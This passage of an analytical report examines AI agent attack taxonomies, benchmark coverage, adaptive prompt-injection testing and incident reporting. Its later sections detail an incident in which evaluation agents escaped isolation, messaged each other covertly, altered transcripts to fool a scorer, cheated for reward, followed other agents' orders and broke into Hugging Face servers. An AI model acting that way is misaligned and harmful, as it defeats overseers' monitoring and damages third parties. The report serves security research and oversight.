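| Entries in the six cells | 409 | 507 | 81% |
| Entries in the four fully covered cells | 278 | 507 | 55% |
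| Entries in HarmBench's four cells that its methods could match | 20 at most | 364 | 5% |

The 409 entries are the 364 in HarmBench's cells plus the 45 for hijacking through indirect injection. Iyer and colleagues also report the higher figure, about 80%, but reject it because benchmarks score higher on it by testing what researchers already write about most. Safety bypass has 377 entries and service disruption has 27, but the gap may only reflect that fewer people have studied service disruption.

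That objection is fair, but a worse problem is that the 81% figure counts every entry in a cell as tested if a benchmark has a few tests anywhere in that cell. HarmBench lists 18 methods in its text and 20 in its detailed table. Even if each matched a different entry, they would cover only about 5% of the 364 entries, and three of them are versions of the same attack, GCG. A vendor could quote 81% and a critic 5%, and both figures would be calculated correctly, which is how coverage theatre works in evaluation too.

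The cell for stealing information through indirect injection counts towards the 25% but is empty, because the team found no such attack in its papers. Yet 544 of InjecAgent's cases belong there. The taxonomy probably classes these thefts as hijacking, since the agent has to act to send the data out. The theft from the office worker could go in either cell, so two testers could disagree about which one they had covered.

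### How far to trust the yardstick

The research team added 106 of the 507 entries to cover attacks that none of the 932 papers mentioned, such as injection through a calendar invitation. These attacks appear in other security writing or seemed possible to the team. A checklist for testers should include them, but the total then depends partly on how many the team thought of. Without these 106 entries, the 81% figure would be somewhere between 76% and 97%, depending on which cells the entries are in.

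A language model found and sorted the attacks, and its mistakes could have affected what the taxonomy contains. They can't have changed the 25% figure much, because people placed the benchmarks. In a check of 13 papers, the model missed 9 of 85 attacks. All 9 were lesser-known attacks, which benchmarks are probably also most likely to miss. The collection of papers included only 8 of 26 relevant papers cited in an independent survey, although the taxonomy already had every technique from the other 18.

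Equal weights are harder to defend. The 25% figure counts a cell with 125 entries the same as a cell with one, and it ignores how much damage the attacks in each cell do. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) rates each threat by severity and by the kinds of system it applies to, which is more useful for a company. The firm in the running example would give data theft through injection a lot of weight and most of HarmBench's cells very little, because its agent reads strangers' documents all day and its staff have little reason to ask it for harmful text.

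A taxonomy used to measure coverage also can't reveal attacks that it omits. Nguyen and colleagues count one of their 193 multi-agent threats as covered when a framework gives at least moderate guidance on it. By that count, OWASP covers 65.3% of the threats and ATLAS covers 52.8%, so a company that had a test for everything in ATLAS could still have no test for about half of them. If the study had counted only threats for which a framework gives a direct and specific mitigation, the figures would have been 14.5% for OWASP and 9.8% for ATLAS.

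### Agent benchmarks since 2024

Testers have built many more agent benchmarks than the audit looked at. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, compared 40 published between April 2023 and March 2026 with a list of ten risks. Nine benchmarks focus on risks from several agents working together, seven on memory, six on privacy and five on indirect injection. Robustness, which includes behaving consistently when someone rewords a request, is the only risk on the list that no benchmark focuses on.

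By that measure, testers cover nine risks out of ten. This is higher than the audit's 25% partly because the set of benchmarks is larger and partly because the list has no category for service disruption, so a lack of tests for it doesn't count as a gap. One of the 40 benchmarks, SafeRAG, tests a form of denial of service, but Li and colleagues count it under memory.

They warn that such counts overstate how deeply benchmarks test a risk. Of the 40 benchmarks, 34 run in simplified test environments and only one runs on live systems. Twenty-four of the 40 don't measure whether the agent can still do its job, so an agent that refused every request would get a perfect score. *GreyZone* (2026) makes the related point that results from tools built for a benchmark may not hold for agents that companies have deployed.

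Memory is the most relevant case for the office worker. The seven memory benchmarks report high success rates for attackers. One of them, MINJA, planted false memories through ordinary queries in 98.2% of attempts. But *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) found no benchmark that covers attacks that begin in one session and take effect in another. The two surveys probably looked at different benchmarks and defined the boundary between sessions differently. A firm would have to read the test cases to find out whether anyone has tested its own problem, because the category name doesn't show which attacks were tested.

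The newer benchmarks mostly have their own categories:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Size | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Security Bench | Prompt injection, memory poisoning, hidden triggers in planning | 400 attack tasks | Its own, by how the attack arrives |
| MCP-SafetyBench | Attacks through MCP | 20 attack types | Its own, by whether the attack is on the server, host or user side |
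| MCPTox | Malicious instructions in tool descriptions | 1,312 cases on 45 live servers | Its own |
| TAMAS | Attacks on groups of agents | 300 attack tasks | Its own, six attack types |
| RAS-Eval | Attacks on agents that use real tools | 80 basic cases, 3,802 with variations | 11 from a public list, CWE |

The sizes come from Li and colleagues, *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) and *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026). RAS-Eval is the only one of the five that maps its tests to an established public taxonomy, the Common Weakness Enumeration. Because that taxonomy lists software flaws rather than attackers' actions, it doesn't help compare the results with ATLAS.

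Adding these five benchmarks to the Palo Alto Networks matrix might not raise the 25% by much, because most of them test forms of indirect injection and the matrix has no separate cell for a poisoned memory or a dishonest fellow agent. For defenders of agents, though, they are a large advance on InjecAgent, and one made without a common taxonomy. The field went from two benchmarks in 2023 to 40 by early 2026, and Li and colleagues say the designers worked largely independently. So far, taxonomies have been more useful for finding gaps in existing benchmarks than for getting anyone to fill them.

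Attack taxonomies also leave out unintended harm. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) rebuilds reported incidents in which agents did damage during ordinary work and tests what caused them. A tester who started from ATLAS would have no reason to write those tests.

### Competitions and system cards

In a red-teaming competition, the organisers choose the scenarios and the participants invent the attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from 2025, and 8,648 succeeded. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent do something harmful without showing any sign of it in its reply to the user.

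The 41 scenarios cover agents that use tools (18), write code (15) or operate a screen (8). After the attacks were submitted, a language model labelled the strategies in each one, and the team grouped and checked the labels until it had 27 strategies, such as faking the agent's own reasoning. This order makes sense for a young field, because the list reflects what people tried. The strategies that worked best differed between settings, and only one ranked in the top three in more than one setting. A tester who covered all 27 strategies on a coding agent would therefore still know little about an office assistant.

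The competition's results also depend on whether successes are counted per attempt or per scenario. Only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded, but participants succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). The rate per attempt describes a single try by a typical participant, so the rate per scenario matters more to a firm facing a determined attacker.

The competition covers only part of the running example. The attacker and the agent each had a single turn, so nobody could plant a note in one session and have it take effect in another. Participants also saw the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to cause, information an outside attacker usually wouldn't have.

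Gray Swan has repeated the competition through 2026. Developers now cite it in system cards, which describe a model's safety tests at release. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists the harms it covers as leaking private data, destroying data, compromising a system and making unintended payments. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 was more robust than any of its earlier models on an external benchmark for indirect injection.

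Developers group their other results in different ways. In early 2026, Anthropic gave attack success rates for four kinds of agent setting, according to VentureBeat, while OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 had no such breakdown and didn't show how the rates changed with repeated attempts. OpenAI's August update for GPT-5.6 separates direct from indirect attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the Sol version's failure rates as about 0.05% for direct attacks and 3.77% for indirect ones. A single average would have hidden this roughly 75-fold difference. But categories based on settings, harms and delivery routes don't correspond to one another or to those in ATLAS. A buyer comparing two developers on memory poisoning would first have to work out which tests, if any, involved it.

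### Attackers who adapt

All these categories describe the kind of attack a tester tried, not how much effort went into it. In a static test, the designers write the attack texts before they know anything about the defence, while an adaptive attacker revises the text after seeing how the agent responds. Both tests count as indirect prompt injection and fill the same cell.

Defences that stop a benchmark's fixed attacks can still fail against new ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested defences on AgentDojo's tasks with a small open model. Several defences that let through few of the benchmark's own attacks let through up to 50% once an automated attacker could revise its text. *AutoDojo* (2026) generates new attacks for the same kind of task. These succeeded at a meaningful rate against most defences that had stopped the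 fixed attacks. One filter, PIGuard, stopped every fixed attack on every model.

*AutoDojo* also describes two defences, CaMeL and ROPE, that rewording alone shouldn't defeat. They track where information came from and restrict what the agent may do with it, so the exact words matter much less, provided the rules are correct. A buyer can't tell from a static score of nearly zero whether a defence is of this kind or one that rewording could defeat.

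Human testers are also good at adapting their attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), an automated search beat a selected set of defences in 69% of cases, while human testers together beat them in all cases. Automated attackers have improved since then. The Hacker News (2026) reports that GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to attack its other models, broke GPT-5.1 by indirect injection in more scenarios than human testers did. The two comparisons involved different targets, so they don't show exactly when automated attackers overtook people, but testers no longer need a large group of people to produce a strong adaptive attack.

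A failed adaptive attack can also make a defence look stronger than it is. *RAISED* (2026) tested a defence of the same name against an automated attacker that improves by learning from partial successes. The attacker got no useful feedback, so it could not improve. The paper therefore claims results only for static attackers.

The attacks in a fixed set may also have been collected against models that were easy to break. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Those that beat Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44–81% of the time, while none that beat the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. For safety reasons, they published only 95 attacks, all of which beat Qwen and failed on every closed model. A developer who tested a closed model with only the public set would learn almost nothing, even though the attacks are recent, real and correctly labelled.

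A taxonomy can still help by showing whether a set of attempts is varied enough. Damianakis and Psounis found that attackers in one adaptive competition favoured ways of constructing text that curated benchmarks rarely include. A tester could use their six classes to spread attempts across constructions instead of trying a hundred versions of one. That would widen coverage within a single ATLAS cell, though the coverage percentage wouldn't show it.

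Fixed tests remain useful for checking that an update hasn't brought back an old weakness. Results from adaptive tests are harder to compare because they depend on the attacker's skill. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate so that criminals can't get hold of it. This is sensible, but it presumably also means nobody outside the company can repeat the tests that rely on it, such as the one behind the 0.05% failure rate for direct attacks. Developers need both kinds of result, each labelled as fixed or adaptive.

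### What a useful coverage report would state

Several papers propose improvements to evaluation reports. *AgentAtlas* (2026) scores benchmarks 0, 1 or 2 on each of six aspects of agent behaviour, so a passing mention counts for less than a thorough test. Li and colleagues want benchmarks to state the agent's permissions, the realism of the environment, the severity of each failure and how often the agent refuses harmless requests. *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a small core of tests mapped to OWASP and ATLAS, plus one or two realistic scenarios for each family of attack.

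A tester who tries an attack only a few times can miss that it works. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, the rate for Opus 4.5, and attempts are independent, a tester who makes 20 attempts has about a 90% chance of seeing no successes and might mark the entry as safe. The tester would need about 600 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

For the office worker's agent, an invented report on one ATLAS entry might look like this.

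| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Entry and taxonomy version | AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory, ATLAS July 2026 |
| System tested | The agent as deployed, with its real permissions and email tool |
| Variety of tests | Notes planted by email, web page and shared file, in all six PIAtlas classes, and retrieved in a later session |
| Attacker | 200 fixed texts, then 600 attempts by a model that sees each failure |
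| Result | 0 fixed texts and 9 adaptive attempts succeeded, in 2 of 12 scenarios |
| Severity | Both scenarios exposed customer records |
| Effect on normal work | The agent refused to save 4 of 100 harmless notes |
| Not tested | Notes shared between several agents |

A heat map would show this entry as a single green cell. The table shows that the defence works against known texts, that a persistent attacker can still get customer records, and that nobody has checked shared notes. It also gives another tester enough detail to repeat the work or move the results to a different taxonomy.

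Few firms could do this for all 101 techniques in ATLAS, and most don't need to. They can leave out entries that don't apply to their agent, give the reason, and focus their attempts on the attacks that would do the most damage. After each update, they can rerun a smaller set. *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* suggests blocking an update if the success rate of attacks by any route rises by more than two percentage points. Without a separate check for each route, an improvement against direct attacks could hide a new weakness in how the agent handles documents.

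## Whether a shared taxonomy improves incident reporting

Evaluations can only test for attacks that somebody has thought of. Defenders depend on reports from attacked organisations to learn what attackers actually do to agents. Common labels could help readers recognise when two reports describe the same attack, count attacks over time and warn others in terms their security tools already use.

Suppose the outsider who stole customer records from the office worker's firm does the same to a second firm. The first firm reports a data leak through an email assistant, and the second reports a malfunctioning chatbot. Someone searching for one report would miss the other. If both firms used the ATLAS labels for memory poisoning and theft through an agent's tools, a search for those labels would find both reports, along with any others filed under them. To show that the same outsider was responsible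 for both thefts, an investigator would still need details such as the email address that received the records.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. According to OpenAI's technical report, its staff made the connection on 20 July, after finding Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had come across the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. The companies matched their reports through specific traces like those near the bottom of Bianco's pyramid, and could not have done so through technique labels because too many attacks share the same ones.

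Labels are more useful for counting. Guru and colleagues labelled their cases with ATT&CK and worked with Verizon to include some of their results in its 2026 data breach report. But people who count incidents also have to agree on what one incident is. The July breach could count as one incident, as two (one at each company), or as several if the agents' misuse of other companies' services counts separately. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions more than 17,000 recorded events. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates that about 700 agents took part.

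Labels probably help most with warnings. Elastic matched each stage of the Hugging Face intrusion to detection rules that its customers could switch on the same day. It could do this because the intruder, though unfamiliar, used familiar methods. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) reports similar advice from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which says that criminals who attack networks with AI agents use the same techniques as before, but with greater speed and scale. A technique label doesn't record speed or scale, so a warning has to give them separately.

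### What a record needs besides the technique

The table below is an invented record of the attack on the office worker's agent.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Techniques and taxonomy version | AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory; Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (ATLAS, July 2026) |
| System | An office assistant that reads documents and keeps notes between sessions; model and software versions |
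| Permissions | Could read every customer record and email anyone without approval |
| Who directed the agent | An outsider, through a planted document |
| Evidence | The document, the saved note and the tool logs from both sessions |
| Specific traces | The receiving email address and the wording of the note |
| Harm | 1,200 customer records left the firm |
| Confidence | High that the note caused the theft; low on how the document reached the firm |
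| Corrections | On day 9 the firm raised the number of records from 900 to 1,200 |

Another firm could use the permissions field to check whether the same attack would work on its own agent. The technique labels alone wouldn't be enough, since an agent that needs approval to send email can also have its memory poisoned. The confidence field has a separate entry for each claim because a firm is often sure of one part of the incident and guessing at another.

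Corrections to public statements about an incident need dates, so that they preserve what each organisation knew and why it changed its account. After the Hugging Face breach, the companies involved revised several public statements, including one about how strongly the evidence connected the agents to the test's answer key. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, doesn't treat these revisions as a failure of public reporting, because dated corrections preserve that record.

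An incident record needs more information if an agent misbehaved without an attacker. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions METR wants investigators to answer, including which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed, whether it tried to deceive people and whether its training had rewarded similar behaviour. A firm that only uses an agent could rarely answer the training question, because the developer has the training records.

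### Where reports go now

MITRE's AI incident sharing service accepts reports about deployed AI systems and passes anonymised information to other contributors. Anonymity should encourage companies to report, but it may remove details that would link two attacks.

MITRE can also investigate incidents itself. On 9 February 2026 the Center for Threat-Informed Defense published its investigation of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act across a user's systems. It covered four cases, the earliest from 25 January:

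- A researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet and could read the credentials stored behind them.
- Researchers published a poisoned add-on as a demonstration, and it reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour.
- A researcher found that one click on a malicious link could give an attacker control of the user's machine.
- Researchers at the security company HiddenLayer used a web page to plant lasting instructions in the agent, which then took orders from a remote server.

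The investigators labelled all four cases with ATLAS and combined them in one graph, which showed that prompt injection, tool invocation and changes to the agent's configuration recurred. The common labels allowed this comparison even though the four original reports described different flaws. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, goes further and calls the recurring techniques chokepoints "that adversaries rely on". But all four cases came from researchers, so they can't show what attackers rely on.

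The investigation took about two weeks, and its report shows signs of haste. The report describes seven new techniques as unique to OpenClaw but also states that people had demonstrated or used all the techniques elsewhere. It lists the mitigations for three techniques as still under investigation. One label, Prompt Smuggling via Public-Facing Application, had become Prompt Infiltration by July. Defenders were probably better off with an imperfect report in February than a polished one in the summer. The Center calls the investigation the first of a series, and Cunningham and Dotter describe a faster process for responding to major AI incidents.

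Public databases cover a wider range of harm. The AI Incident Database collects news stories and other accounts of harm involving AI, and its editors group reports of the same event. The OECD's monitor finds incidents in the news automatically. Both depend heavily on what journalists hear about, so they will miss most thefts that companies handle quietly. That may be another reason prompt injection ranks higher on OWASP's list than in the incident data.

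NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. ("Super Intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI.) The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's rules or security measures. They also want companies to prepare for near-misses, which create a foreseeable risk of a control incident without causing one.

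OpenAI had several warnings of this kind before the July breach. In late May, one of its teams saw agents communicating through an improvised message board. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to agents using such a board, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, another team found that agents had taken administrator control of the system hosting the board. The leaders handling that case didn't know that the board existed or why it mattered. They needed a record of the May sighting somewhere they would look, and the exact technique label would hardly have helped them.

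### What the state laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows 72 hours. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the act applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the fine for a first violation can reach $1 million.

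Neither law requires technique labels. Under SB 53, the reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain-language description and whether the developer was using the model internally. This seems reasonable for a form that someone may complete in a day. But from 2027 the California office must also publish yearly summaries that anonymise and combine the reports it receives. Its staff will have to sort the descriptions into their own categories unless they add a field for labels.

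Most attacks on agents fall outside these laws. The office worker's firm doesn't develop advanced models, and SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk. The firm might have to report the theft under ordinary data breach laws, but those require it to disclose whose data it lost, not how the attacker manipulated the agent.

### An intrusion without an attacker

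The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible. Of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, 93% came from those 198.

The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They left each other messages in a shared store of software packages, then exploited flaws in that store to reach the internet. There they found Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, moved deeper into the company's network and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes these as dangerous actions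 "that no human directed".

The table below compares what the agents did with the closest labels in ATT&CK and ATLAS.

| What the agents did | Closest label | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Ran code on Hugging Face's servers through flaws in how they processed datasets | Exploit Public-Facing Application | Well |
| Collected credentials from those servers | Unsecured Credentials | Well |
| Sent commands to the servers through a public dataset | Web Service, under Command and Control | Well |
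| Left each other messages in the package store | None | ATLAS covers an attacker controlling compromised systems, and nobody had compromised these agents |
| Altered the results that their transcripts recorded | Perhaps a technique under Defense Impairment | Poorly, because they wanted to fool an automated scorer |
| Followed other agents' instructions | Perhaps LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | Unclear, because the senders were agents taking the same test |

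The network labels fit Hugging Face's side of the incident because its computers were in the same position as any victim's. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* calls the techniques mundane and the autonomy new. The labels fit less well on OpenAI's side, where the agents were supposed to be doing a job for the company.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) defines all 16 of its tactics by what "the adversary" is doing. An analyst at Hugging Face could treat the agents as the adversary, but would also have to identify the purpose of their actions, which is what a tactic is meant to record. The two investigations describe that purpose differently. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, because many were already confident that their tasks were impossible. OpenAI's technical report emphasises attempts to find or steal solutions.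 Both motives could be present among 700 agents. The investigators could read the agents' written reasoning, and an analyst who has only network logs can't expect to identify the purpose more reliably than they did.

The agencies' definitions deal with part of the problem. An event is a control incident if an AI system is its source, and a cybersecurity incident if a computer system or its information is the target. The July breach was therefore a control incident at OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident at Hugging Face. NIST, NSA and CISA consider an agent that obeys an adversary's prompt injection to be following instructions, so they don't count the injection as the primary cause of a control incident. Under this rule, the theft from the office worker's firm would be only a cybersecurity incident.

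Instructions from other agents don't fit neatly into either category. OpenAI reported that one agent hesitated because it recognised that it shouldn't do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm". Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The second agent wasn't the operator, and calling it an adversary seems odd when both were trying to beat the same test. METR found that such direction was common. Of 30 randomly sampled agent runs, nine had received assignments that originated with a single coordinating agent.

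### Whether one taxonomy should cover both

The best argument for a single taxonomy is that a victim needs the same defences whatever caused the intrusion. Hugging Face had to fix the same flaws and replace the same credentials whether the intrusion came from a criminal or from a test that had gone wrong. It also had to choose labels before it knew which it was. If misbehaving agents had a separate list of techniques, Hugging Face would have started with one list and switched to the other five days later.

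But the developer has different problems to fix. OpenAI identified four patterns behind the breach: cheating to earn a reward, persisting with seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without permission and adopting goals from other agents. An attack matrix has no obvious place for these causes. ATLAS's mitigations for agents, such as restricting tool use when the agent has read untrusted data, wouldn't correct training that rewarded cheating.

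A combined list could also distort the evidence about attackers. The July breach was a real incident without an attacker, so MITRE would have to decide whether to count its techniques as realized. If it did, a buyer who filters ATLAS for realized techniques would see some that criminals may never have tried.

It would make sense to use one list of techniques for both kinds of incident, another list for causes, and a separate field for who or what directed the agent. That field needs to allow for an outsider, the user, the operator, another agent, nobody and "unknown". An analyst could then count every theft of credentials by an agent, or only those that an outsider directed. Cisco instead listed autonomy failures among attackers' objectives. MITRE could keep most of its technique entries under this scheme, though it would have to reword the tactics.

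### Labels assigned before the facts are known

Hugging Face published its first account about three days after the agents' last significant activity on its systems, which is roughly how long New York will give developers to report an incident. The account described an outside attacker using an autonomous system, though Hugging Face could not tell whether the system ran on a hosted model with its safeguards broken or an unrestricted open model. The description of the methods has held up fairly well, but there was no outside attacker.

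Deepwatch, a company that monitors its customers' networks, labelled the breach with ATT&CK and ATLAS techniques soon after OpenAI's first statement. Its table has ten rows, nine for ATT&CK and one for ATLAS. The table lists the "Autonomous OpenAI Evaluation Agent" as an intrusion set, a term that threat intelligence analysts normally use for the activity of one organised group of attackers. But OpenAI and METR later described hundreds of agents running on two models, and said that some of the agents interfered with each other.

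Some of Deepwatch's labels are also doubtful. It used Impair Defenses, which MITRE had retired in April, for activity that mixed real actions with decoys. Decoys hide an intrusion without disabling any defence, so the Stealth tactic would probably have fit better. Deepwatch also placed Command and Scripting Interpreter under Defense Evasion, whereas ATT&CK places it under Execution. Deepwatch still gave its customers something to search for within days, but an analyst who copied the table into a database would copy the mistakes too. OpenAI's own narrative of the intrusion has no technique identifiers to check the labels against.

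There is some evidence on how reliably people and models classify AI incidents, but none of it measures agreement on ATLAS labels. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, 2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents and two taxonomies applied to them. They found that some kinds of incident are inherently ambiguous and that editors can't avoid uncertainty about the facts.

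METR had a similar problem within a single incident. It used AI models to sort the agents' messages, but it merged attempts to trick the scorer with attempts to tamper with logs because the models were so poor at telling them apart. Its count of agents interested in altering their transcripts also depended on the definition. A narrow definition gave at least 20% of the agents, while earlier, looser ones gave around 50%. If one company used the narrow definition in its incident reports and another used a looser one, a reader might think the second company had more than twice the problem of the first.

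### Missing and withheld evidence

Investigators can only label what they find in the records, and some records of the July breach are unreliable. METR found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined. All the changes it found were small tests, but it couldn't rule out larger ones that were harder to detect. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication. An incident record should include both until someone explains the difference.

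The amount of evidence is also a difficulty. METR had more than 70,000 messages and files to examine, as well as the transcripts, and spent six days on OpenAI's premises. It relied heavily on AI agents, which it calls "often-unreliable". Hugging Face also used AI to analyse its logs, but the commercial models it tried first refused to process real attack commands, so it switched to an open model on its own computers. A smaller company without that option might have reported much less.

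OpenAI decided what METR could investigate. The agreed questions covered the agents' actions and reasoning, but not how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked or whether the breach was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR says the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions, and praises OpenAI for sharing so much. It also admits that it didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

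A commenter on the LessWrong version of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive". The commenter wanted neutral investigators to have the same kind of access as the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a crash, by law if necessary. That access would solve a problem that no taxonomy can, because nobody can fill in "how it arose in training" on an incident record if the developer doesn't allow them to ask.

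Companies have legal reasons for caution. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew the source. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive as believing there was "no malicious intent", but adds that the breach would probably raise questions about liability. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

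In such a dispute, a label can look like an admission. "Exploit Public-Facing Application" describes a break-in, while "control incident" sounds more like an industrial accident. CrowdStrike and other outside experts were helping OpenAI's lawyers. Companies often use this arrangement after a breach, and it can keep some findings confidential. OpenAI still published a detailed report, but a company with more to hide could omit the labels or choose the mildest ones. Regulators could reduce this temptation by stating that a technique label describes an action and doesn't assign blame.

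### What victims need

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the government's guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed". The agencies do ask developers to coordinate with affected parties and set up channels for outsiders to report incidents. But they wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or test agents, and a victim can use a developer's reporting channel only if it knows which developer to contact.

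Hugging Face detected the intrusion, removed the agents and warned its users on its own. It didn't learn where the agents had come from until a week after their last significant attack. The most useful thing OpenAI could have sent it earlier was a list of the stolen credentials and affected systems, with times. Technique labels would have added little, since Hugging Face could already see what the agents were doing.

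A shared taxonomy is more useful to the next potential victim, which needs to know what to look for, than to the current one. The current victim mostly needs specific details quickly, and the developer often has them first. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after the breach became public, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.
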